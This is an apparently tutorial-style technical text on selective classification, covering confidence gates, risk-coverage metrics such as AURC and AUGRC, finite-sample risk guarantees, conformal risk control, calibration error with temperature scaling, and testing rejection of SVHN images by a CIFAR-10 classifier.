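The gate removed 60% of the errors but also discarded 700 correct answers. Rejecting 1,000 images at random would have removed about 50 errors and left accuracy at 95%. A perfect gate rejecting the same number would have removed all 500 errors and 500 correct answers, for a gated accuracy of 100%. Even a perfect gate can't reach 100% if it accepts more than 9,500 images, because only 9,500 answers are correct. If it accepts 9,800, gated accuracy is at most 96.9%.

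Raising the threshold usually increases gated accuracy, but not always. Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising it never lowers gated accuracy if and only if, for every band of scores, the predictions inside the band are no more accurate on average than those above it. If a stricter threshold in the example rejected another 1,000 images, only 10 of them misclassified, the rejected band would be 99% accurate. This is higher than the accuracy on the remaining images, so gated accuracy would fall from 97.8% to 97.6%.

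Doku found such reversals in film ratings when the test data came from a later period than the training data. A confidence score based on the number of past observations produced three reversals, as many as abstaining at random. Scores based on ensemble disagreement or on how recent the observations were produced one or two. A builder can check for reversals by computing gated accuracy on held-out data at a series of thresholds.

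### The risk-coverage curve and its area

A single threshold gives only one value for coverage and one for gated accuracy. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, which is one minus gated accuracy, against coverage for every possible threshold. In the example, selective risk is 2.2% at 90% coverage and 5% at full coverage.

These curves can reveal differences on one dataset between confidence scores that perform equally well on another. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* compared the largest softmax probability with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with some units randomly switched off and treats variation in the output as uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 the curves were nearly identical. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate on the answered images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

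Rabanser measures the gap between a curve and the one a perfect ranking would produce, and attributes it to five sources of error, including label noise, limits of the classifier and ranking mistakes. Calibration alone can't correct the ranking mistakes.

To compare many methods, researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If $r(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$, then

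$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc.$$

AURC is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call it the most common summary of this kind but argue that it gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. The most confident prediction is accepted at every coverage, so if it is wrong, selective risk is 100% when the gate accepts one input, at least 50% when it accepts two, and so on. With 20 predictions, an error at the top of the ranking adds 0.180 to AURC, while an error in tenth place adds only 0.038.

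As a result, AURC can prefer a system that is worse in both of the respects that matter, the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the ranking. The ranking has its own measure, the failure AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here are two invented systems with 20 predictions each, ranked from most to least confident:

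| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1, 19, 20 | 8, 12, 14, 16 |
| Accuracy without a gate | 85% | 80% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.114 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.054 | 0.080 |

System A is more accurate and ranks its predictions better, yet its AURC is much worse, almost entirely because of one confident error.

The last row shows the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk divides the accepted errors by all inputs, including the rejected ones. In the example of 10,000 images it is 200/10,000, or 2%, compared with a selective risk of 2.2%. Because the denominator no longer shrinks at low coverage, the weight of an error falls steadily with its position in the ranking. If $a$ is the accuracy without a gate and $A$ is the failure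 AUROC, the area is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Raising either $a$ or $A$ lowers the AUGRC if the other stays the same. The AUGRC is the share of inputs that are both misclassified and accepted, averaged over all coverages. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, it is 2.5% if the score is random and 0.125% if the score ranks predictions perfectly.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking than a network with dropout and an entropy score, but the dropout network had the better AURC. Four confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused the peaks in the Deep Gamblers curve up to about 27% coverage. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the dataset. In a benchmark of 13 scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top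 three on five of the datasets.

These changes show that the choice of measure matters, but not which measure is right. The argument for AUGRC is that a better classifier or a better ranking should never make the result worse, which seems hard to reject for a general benchmark. But a builder who plans to accept only the most confident 20% of inputs has more reason to worry about errors at the top of the ranking. AUGRC averages over coverages this builder will never use, and Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over the relevant range instead. They also keep selective risk for evaluating a deployed system with a fixed threshold.

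### What a finite sample can guarantee

The error rate on a validation set is only an estimate of the error rate in use. For a threshold fixed in advance, the estimate's precision depends on the number of accepted inputs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the estimation error. If the gate accepts $n$ inputs, the probability that the observed selective risk (the error rate on accepted inputs) differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With 95% confidence, the two are within 1.4 percentage points of each other for 9,000 accepted inputs, and within 13.6 points for 100.

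Choosing the threshold on the same data adds a bias. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) describes a naive rule that picks the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit. With thousands of candidate thresholds, this rule tends to pick one where the validation data happen to contain few errors, so the true error rate is often above the limit. A certified rule requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate to be within the limit, which leaves a margin for chance. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on every input.

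Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, was an early version of this for deep networks. The builder supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled examples, a target error rate $r^*$ and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. The procedure sorts the examples by score and tries the threshold in the middle. It counts the $n$ accepted examples and the $k$ errors among them, and solves this equation for $b$:

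$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. The solution is an error rate high enough that seeing so few errors would be very unlikely. If $b$ is below $r^*$, the procedure tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. It halves the range each time and finishes after $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps, which is 13 steps for 5,000 examples. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps accounts for the repeated attempts. The procedure returns the last threshold and its bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that this bound can be far from the target if the score ranks inputs badly. *When should we trust the annotation?*, a 2026 paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the same procedure.

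Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 93.54%. They chose thresholds on half of the 10,000 standard test pictures, with $\delta = 0.001$, and measured the results on the other half:

| Target error rate | Error rate on accepted test pictures | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
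| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.72% | 97.8% |

The test error rate stayed below the target every time, which is good evidence that the gate worked. However, the published bounds seem tighter than the equation allows. For the 1% target, the gate accepted about 3,911 of the 5,000 pictures used to choose the threshold, with about 31 errors. The equation then gives a bound of roughly 1.5%, while the paper reports 0.99%. A builder who needs a 1% guarantee at this level of confidence should recompute the bound and expect lower coverage than the table shows.

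Jung and Lau prove a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so the builder can choose freely after looking at the validation data. Let $N$ be the number of validation samples, $M$ the number that are accepted and wrong, and $\hat c$ the observed coverage. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold with $\hat c > \epsilon_N$ satisfies

$$\text{gated accuracy} \ge 1 - \frac{M/N + \epsilon_N}{\hat c - \epsilon_N}, \qquad \epsilon_N = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

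The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed share of samples below a cut-off can be from the true share, for all cut-offs at once. Jung and Lau apply it once to the accepted samples and once to the accepted errors. They then calculate the bound using the worst case for both, with more errors and lower coverage than observed.

In their example from earlier, with 380 errors among 7,600 accepted samples out of 10,000, observed gated accuracy is 95%. For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_N \approx 0.0148$, so the true gated accuracy is at least

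$$1 - \frac{0.038 + 0.0148}{0.76 - 0.0148} \approx 92.9\%.$$

If the threshold had been fixed in advance, the exact binomial calculation would give a lower bound of 94.6% for the same counts. Part of the difference comes from allowing the threshold to be chosen afterwards, and part comes from a looser inequality. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* uses the exact calculation but divides $\delta$ by the number of samples to correct for every candidate threshold, which would give about 93.8% here.

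The uniform bound is especially weak at low coverage. If a gate accepts 500 of 10,000 samples and all 500 are classified correctly, the bound guarantees a gated accuracy of only 58%, whereas the exact calculation for a threshold fixed in advance gives 99.4%. The bound also requires that the classifiers haven't been trained or adjusted with the validation samples. Jung and Lau train a second group of networks on inputs that the first group rejects, and they note that the bound doesn't certify the combined system.

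Another way to avoid the correction is to split the data again and choose the threshold on separate development data. The calibration data then test a single fixed rule, so there is no need to correct for the other candidates. This gives a tighter bound but leaves fewer examples for each step. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses formal proofs to decide which mathematical answers to accept, proves a guarantee both for this approach and for choosing the threshold after seeing the calibration errors, which requires a correction for all the candidates.

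### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty differently, by returning a set of labels, such as "cat or dog", that is large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control extends this guarantee to losses other than missing the true label. In this literature, "coverage" often means the share of sets that contain the true label, so a reported coverage of 90% may have nothing to do with abstention.

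*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines label sets with a gate. One threshold determines which inputs to accept, and another determines how many labels to return for each accepted input. Selecting inputs can invalidate the guarantee, because conformal methods rely on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new input would not change their joint probability. A gate fitted only to the calibration examples can break exchangeability because the new input is left out of the fitting.

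Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. The first includes the new input when computing the gate's threshold, which treats all examples alike but requires repeating the computation for every input. Its theorem limits the average loss on accepted inputs, but doesn't cover a further search that makes the label sets smaller. The second computes both thresholds once and adds safety margins, and its guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of calibration data. The two performed almost identically in tests, so the second is usually the practical choice.

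On CIFAR-10, with a target coverage of 70% and a target loss of 0.10, the reusable version had an average loss of 0.096 at $\delta = 0.05$, and its sets contained 2.45 labels on average. For a user who needs one answer, this is much weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's error rate of 0.92% at 78.6% coverage. The networks differ, so the comparison doesn't show which procedure is better, but it does show that a guarantee can hold even when an answer is too vague to use.

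A limit on errors alone doesn't stop a system from rejecting nearly everything. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) therefore jointly certify a maximum error on accepted inputs, a minimum coverage, and a minimum utility, which is the value of the accepted answers minus a penalty for abstentions. They use one part of the data to train the model, another to fix the candidate thresholds and targets, and a third, only once, for certification. If no candidate passes, the procedure reports that the targets are infeasible.

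The method's benefit depends on the task. On COCO, a collection of photographs in which the model labels every pixel, the method certified an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than a simpler bound did. On ADE20K, another collection of scenes, the simpler bound did better.

All these guarantees assume that deployment data come from the same distribution as the validation data. Some proofs require independent draws from one distribution and others only exchangeability, but neither assumption holds if the camera changes, the mix of classes changes, or house numbers appear among the images of animals and vehicles. Yu and Liu state that they claim no robustness to such shifts. More validation data from the old distribution doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate for that distribution more precise. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the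 assumption of independent draws by updating the system as it runs, but this requires at least partial feedback on the system's answers.

### Misleading results

The earlier gate that accepts only the hundred easiest pictures is misleading as well as useless. Even if all 100 answers are right and the threshold was fixed in advance, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is almost 3%.

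Gated accuracies are also often compared at unequal coverage, which can be misleading. Per 10,000 images, a gate with 99% gated accuracy at 50% coverage gives 4,950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, while the earlier gate, with 97.8% at 90% coverage, gives 8,800 right and 200 wrong. To compare the scores, a researcher should set both gates to the same coverage, preferably with the same classifier. Choosing between the two systems as they stand requires weighing errors against abstentions. If an error has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of $c$, the total penalties are $50 + 5{,}000c$ and $200 + 1{,}000c$. The stricter gate has the lower total only if $c$ is below 0.0375, meaning that an error is more than about 27 times as bad as an abstention.

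Tuning a threshold on test data makes a gate look better than it is. If 20 gates each have a true gated accuracy of 95% and accept 500 test images, chance alone gives their results a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If these results varied independently, the best of the 20 would score about 96.8% on average, and a researcher who reported only that gate would claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Gates tested on the same images have related results, which usually reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Using the test set to choose among scores or networks causes the same problem. One sign of a properly frozen threshold is that test coverage misses the target slightly. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment, coverage for the 1% target was 78.2% on the data used to choose the threshold and 78.6% on the test data.

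Good overall figures can hide poor performance on one class. Suppose the 10,000 images in the earlier example include 1,000 cats, and 600 of the 1,000 rejected images are cats. Coverage is then 40% for cats and 95.6% for everything else. If 40 of the 400 accepted cats are wrong, gated accuracy is 90% for cats and 98.1% for the other classes, while overall coverage is still 90% and overall gated accuracy is still 97.8%. Pugnana and colleagues found this kind of imbalance for rare classes in many of the methods they benchmarked. Reporting coverage and gated accuracy for each class reveals the imbalance, but precise estimates for small classes need more data. With 400 accepted cats, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 1.4 points for all 9,000 accepted images.

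## Measuring calibration before and after the gate

A gate uses the confidence score only to decide whether the system answers. If a user also sees the score, or if the builder puts it into Chow's rule, the score has to be calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Gated accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on which answers the gate accepts.

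### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins:

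| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

ECE is 0.053, the sum of the last column. A gate at 0.9 accepts only the 600 predictions in the top bin, so coverage is 60%, gated accuracy is 95%, and ECE among the accepted predictions is 0.03.

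The confidences are the same as before. ECE fell only because the gate rejected the bin with the largest gap. If accuracy had been 78% in the middle bin and 55% in the lowest, ECE would have risen from 0.024 without the gate to 0.03 with it. A builder who shows confidences to users should therefore measure ECE on the accepted predictions, at the threshold the system will use.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, accuracy against average confidence, with one point per bin. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. All three points in the example lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident; points above it would mean underconfidence. Unlike a single number, the diagram also shows which bins are miscalibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion to ECE, the maximum calibration error, which is the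 largest gap in any bin and is 0.10 in the example.

### The effect of bins and sample size

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.91 are all correct, and 100 at 0.99 are correct 90% of the time. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is zero. If the bin is split at 0.95, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.09 in each half, so ECE is 0.09. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, so splitting it can raise ECE but never lower it.

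When a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, the gaps between confidence and accuracy don't cancel when bins are merged, so the number of bins has little effect on ECE. The 1,000 predictions in the table have an average confidence of 0.883 and an accuracy of 0.83, so a single bin also gives an ECE of 0.053. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, found a real case in a terrain classifier for search-and-rescue robots. Its ECE on simulated images was 0.385 and changed by no more than 0.0001 between 5 and 30 bins. The classifier was right on 60.4% of image patches, so its average confidence must have been about 99%.

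Narrow bins have a different problem. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin differs from the confidence by chance, and ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so these differences don't cancel out. Suppose 1,000 predictions all have confidences very close to 0.8 and the classifier is right on 80% of them in the long run. With ten bins of 100 predictions, ECE will be about 0.032 on average. With fifty bins of 20, it will be about 0.07, which is higher than the ECE of the miscalibrated classifier in the table.

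This bias gets worse behind a strict gate because fewer predictions are left to measure. If a gate accepts 50 predictions, all at a confidence of 0.98, a perfectly calibrated classifier will still have an average ECE of about 0.015 when they fall in a single bin. It's therefore risky to draw conclusions from small differences in ECE at low coverage.

Bins that each hold the same number of predictions reduce the bias, according to work by Roelofs and colleagues cited in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024). A researcher can also check the result against measures that need no bins, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) does with the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer,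 0 for a wrong one). It also reflects how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so it can change even when calibration doesn't.

### Temperature scaling

The most common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for modern networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides every logit by a positive constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

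$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The builder proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the logits for each input in the validation set.
2. For a candidate $T$, compute the probabilities and average $-\log p_y$ over the data, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class.
3. Choose the $T$ with the lowest average.
4. Freeze $T$, and measure ECE on the test set.

The loss in step 2 is large for confident mistakes. It is 2.3 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 10%, and 4.6 when it gives 1%. If an overconfident network makes many such mistakes, a higher temperature reduces the loss.

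The photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 gets a 93.6% probability of "cat" at $T = 1$, 73.6% at $T = 2$ and 99.7% at $T = 0.5$. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy without a gate stays the same. But a threshold of 0.9 would accept the photograph at $T = 1$ and reject it at $T = 2$, so the builder has to set the threshold after fitting the temperature.

*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best temperature is typically above 1, because deep classifiers are commonly overconfident. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, however, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two networks to tell normal from abnormal cervical cells and got temperatures of 0.655 and 0.587, so both networks had been underconfident. This may be because they used label smoothing, which replaces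 each certain training label with a slightly uncertain one. For the better network, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.053 to 0.025 and left accuracy at 96.6%.

### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated classifier can still be useless for abstention. Suppose the classifier with 83% accuracy gave every prediction a confidence of 0.83. Its ECE would be zero, but a gate could only accept all of its predictions or none, because they would all have the same confidence.

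A badly calibrated classifier can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose the same classifier gives its 830 right answers a confidence of 0.65 and its 170 wrong ones 0.55. With the two groups in separate bins, ECE is 0.384, but a gate at 0.6 accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

Averages within bins can also hide the mistakes that matter most for a gate. In the table, the top bin contains 30 wrong answers among 600. If the builder lowers every confidence in that bin by 0.03, the bin's contribution to ECE disappears, but the 30 wrong answers still have about the same confidence as the right ones. Gharoun and colleagues criticise ECE on these grounds. Their method uses similarity to labelled examples to guess which predictions are wrong, then lowers the confidence of those predictions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report fewer confident mistakes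 than with standard methods and a competitive ECE.

The Pap smear study measured both properties on the same predictions. Albzour and Lam compared the better network with an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of both, using 917 images in five rounds of training and testing. They judged the ranking by AURC, where lower is better:

| | Better single network | Ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
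| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage at the first error, all rounds pooled | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells classified as normal | 10 | 14 |

The ensemble ranked its predictions better but was less well calibrated. The AURC result is more convincing because it had the same direction in all five rounds, while ECE was worse in four. Each round tested only about 183 images. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated classifier of this accuracy would show an ECE of about 0.01 using one bin, and more using the study's 15 bins. The dramatic-looking coverage at the first error depends on a single confident mistake, which is the weakness that Traub and colleagues found in AURC. The ensemble also missed more abnormal cells, an error that neither ECE nor AURC weights more heavily than a false alarm.

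Albzour and Lam attribute the divergence to averaging, which pulls confidence towards the middle of the range and makes a single network's confident mistakes less confident. They had already scaled each network with its own temperature before averaging the two, so the average was probably underconfident. If so, fitting another temperature to the averaged output should remove some of the calibration error while keeping most of the improvement in ranking.

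### The distance from an ideal gate

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a real gate with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the ideal gate's gated accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of $a$, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The selective classification gap is the ideal gated accuracy minus the real one. The classifier in the table has an accuracy of 83%, so an ideal gate would reach 100% at 60% coverage. The real gate reached 95%, so the gap is 5 percentage points.

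Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by five terms:

$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

- Bayes noise is the error that remains even for the best possible classifier, because some inputs don't determine their label.
- Approximation error arises when the network is too simple to learn the right pattern.
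- Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the gate accepts the wrong inputs. To measure it, they take the average chance of a right answer among the inputs that an ideal ranking would accept, and subtract the same average for the inputs that the gate does accept.
- Statistical error comes from a finite sample and shrinks with the square root of its size.
- The remainder covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

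The list is useful for diagnosis, but the bound can fail as printed, because its formula for approximation error compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the label is "yes". If a classifier always answers "yes" when the true chance of "yes" is 30% for every input, the gap at 30% coverage is 70 points, but noise contributes only 30 and the printed formulas for approximation and ranking give zero. If approximation error instead means the accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier, it adds the missing 40 points. But then noise and approximation always cover the whole gap, and the ranking term counts some mistakes twice. Rabanser and Papernot also say that the terms interact. It's better to treat the terms as a list of causes than to add them up.

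Their experiments don't depend on the bound. On CIFAR-100, they trained a small convolutional network and two larger ones, and compared four confidence scores on each: the largest softmax probability, the same score after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training, and an ensemble of five networks. They averaged the gap over all coverages and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced both slightly, and the ensemble reduced the gap most. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of car models.

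The ensembles in these tests also improved calibration, unlike the one in the Pap smear study. Both results make sense if averaging mainly lowers confidence, which improves calibration in overconfident networks but worsens it in networks that temperature scaling has already corrected.

Other experiments varied the remaining causes. Larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, while gated accuracy was lower on pictures that human annotators disagreed about. Gaps grew as the corruption in CIFAR-10-C became more severe, and were also larger on tissue images from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Rabanser and Papernot therefore recommend a larger network for approximation error, repeated labels for noise, more validation data for statistical error, and adaptation to the new data for shift. For ranking error, they recommend ensembles or a score that also uses the network's features.

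They tested the value of features by training a small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from them. On CIFAR-10, the network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence barely grew during training. On CIFAR-100, the advantage grew clearly for the plain classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but not for the ensemble. This suggests that on harder tasks the features contain information about mistakes that the softmax leaves out, which fits the success of the learned error score in the sleep study.

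### Why recalibration rarely changes the ranking

As Song and colleagues pointed out, a strictly increasing change to the scores does not change which sets of predictions the gate can accept. In the table, mapping 0.98 to 0.95, 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.55 to 0.50 brings ECE to zero. But the same 600 predictions are still the most confident, and 30 of them are still wrong, so gated accuracy at 60% coverage remains 95%. The builder may have to move the threshold to keep that coverage.

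Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy, so the predictions in that bin are tied and the gate can't separate them. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for abstention. They also advise against vector scaling, which adjusts the logits of each class separately. They cite work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both methods made the ranking worse.

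Temperature scaling can't change how images are ranked by confidence when there are two classes. With three or more it can, because the largest probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The earlier example in which doubling the logits reversed the order of two images was temperature scaling with $T = 0.5$. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak, since two images swap if their confidences cross anywhere between 1 and the new temperature. The measurements are better evidence, and they show at most small effects. Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, while Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration may harm it.

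Calibration is optional when a builder sets the threshold on labelled data. It becomes necessary when the threshold comes from a formula such as Chow's rule, or when someone acts on the stated confidence.

### Calibration among accepted answers

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, design the gate for users who need the stated confidence. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor would want to know about the 30%. An ordinary gate favours patients with clear outcomes, who need the model least. Fisch and colleagues instead reject inputs for which the confidence itself is unreliable. A system is selectively calibrated if

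$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = \alpha,\ \text{accepted}) = \alpha$$

for every confidence $\alpha$ that occurs among accepted inputs. A 30% risk is then acceptable as long as about 30% of such patients do develop cancer.

Fisch and colleagues trained only the gate and kept the classifier fixed. The training loss uses pairs of accepted examples with similar confidence, and penalises the gate if the confidence is far from the outcome in both. They trained the gate on many altered copies of the training set to prepare it for unfamiliar data, then tested it on other kinds of alteration. They measured calibration error over a range of coverages, and the area under the resulting curve was 18–25% lower than for typical gates, such as those based on confidence. They don't claim that this improvement carries over to every shift, since it depends on whether the altered copies resemble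 the data the system will receive.

A gate alone can't correct a confidence, so Zollo and colleagues train the gate together with a recalibration method such as temperature scaling, which they call selective recalibration. A single temperature either lowers all confidences or raises them all. If a two-class classifier is right on 85% of the answers it gives at 0.95 confidence and 75% of those at 0.60, no temperature can correct both groups, but if the gate rejects one group, the temperature can fit the other. In tests on medical images and other image classification tasks, they report that selective recalibration gave consistently lower calibration error than a gate alone, recalibration alone, or the two trained in sequence. They note that much of the possible improvement comes from the recalibration, so a builder could reasonably try plain temperature scaling first.

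Selective calibration can reduce gated accuracy. Zollo and colleagues describe a system that must choose between two groups of predictions, both with a stated confidence of 70%, where it is right on 99% of the first group and 70% of the second. A gate that maximises accuracy keeps the first group and has an ECE of 0.29, while a gate designed for calibration keeps the second and has an ECE of zero. The second gate would be a poor choice for a system that returns only labels, because its users don't see the confidence.

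### When abstention itself lowers ECE

Because ECE covers only the answers a system gives, it can look excellent for a system that gives hardly any. The study of search-and-rescue robots included a segmenter, a model that labels the individual pixels of an image, and leaves a pixel unlabelled if its confidence is too low. Argüello Ron and colleagues tested it on 52 simulated images of a disaster arena and on 72 photographs of a physical copy:

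| | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that received a label | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy on scored pixels | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| ECE on scored pixels | 0.448 | 0.035 |

The segmenter's ECE and accuracy were much better in the real world than in the simulation, but it left 99% of the real pixels unlabelled. Argüello Ron and colleagues call the improvement an artefact of abstention. The low ECE is a fair description of the labelled pixels, but it can't support a claim about the rest of the scene. Because the images and the coverage changed together, the study can't show how much of the fall in ECE came from each.

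Temperature scaling made the segmenter's calibration worse on real photographs. A temperature of 18.96, fitted on simulated images, reduced its ECE in simulation from 0.448 to 0.201 but raised it on real photographs from 0.035 to 0.642. Before scaling, the segmenter was nearly certain about the few real pixels it labelled, and nearly always right. Scaling reduced its average confidence to roughly 0.34 while accuracy stayed at 98.5%. For the terrain classifier, which labels every patch, the temperature fitted in simulation reduced ECE on real photographs from 0.403 to 0.067. Whether a temperature transfers seems to depend on whether the confidences have a similar distribution in both sources, and a builder can check this only with labelled data from the new source.

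Any system that can abstain, including a language model, can lower its ECE in the same way, so its ECE means little unless its coverage is also reported.

### Images with no correct label

ECE has an odd meaning for house numbers from SVHN. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for them, so if every answer counts as wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin and the formula reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{conf}_b = \text{average confidence}.$$

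When every prediction on SVHN counts as wrong, ECE equals the classifier's mean confidence, however the predictions are binned. With ten classes, the largest softmax probability is at least 10%, so ECE can't fall below 0.1 at any temperature. A lower ECE means the classifier is less confident on house numbers, but it doesn't show whether a gate can tell them from CIFAR-10 pictures, since confidence may be low on those as well.

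ECE on house numbers is misleading after a gate. Suppose the average confidence on 10,000 house numbers is 0.60, and a gate at 0.9 accepts 500 of them, with an average confidence of 0.96. The gate has rejected 95% of the pictures it should reject, yet ECE has risen from 0.60 to 0.96. If the gate accepted only one house number, at a confidence of 0.99, ECE would rise to 0.99. The share of house numbers that the gate accepts is a much better measure.

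Mixed test sets combine both effects. If the gate in the first example accepts 60 house numbers at a confidence of 0.98 along with its 600 ordinary predictions, gated accuracy falls from 95% to 86.4% and ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.116. Both figures depend on how many house numbers the researcher adds, so researchers should report results for the two kinds of picture separately.

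## Testing rejection on SVHN images

The usual test of how a gate handles unfamiliar images keeps them separate from familiar ones. A researcher trains a classifier on CIFAR-10, fixes the gate, and counts how many of SVHN's house-number images the gate rejects.

### How the test works

The researcher first sets the threshold using held-out CIFAR-10 pictures. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, choose the threshold that accepts 95% of these pictures, which requires no unfamiliar data. The researcher then runs the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures through the system to measure coverage and gated accuracy, and the 26,032 SVHN test pictures, without their digit labels, to measure the rejection rate.

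Before a picture enters the network, software usually subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Both constants have to come from CIFAR-10, even for SVHN images, because a system in use has no information about where a picture came from.

A rejection rate on SVHN means little without the coverage on CIFAR-10 at the same threshold, because a classifier that rejects every image also rejects every SVHN image. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz therefore report both the share of familiar images that the classifier accepts and the share of unfamiliar images that it rejects.

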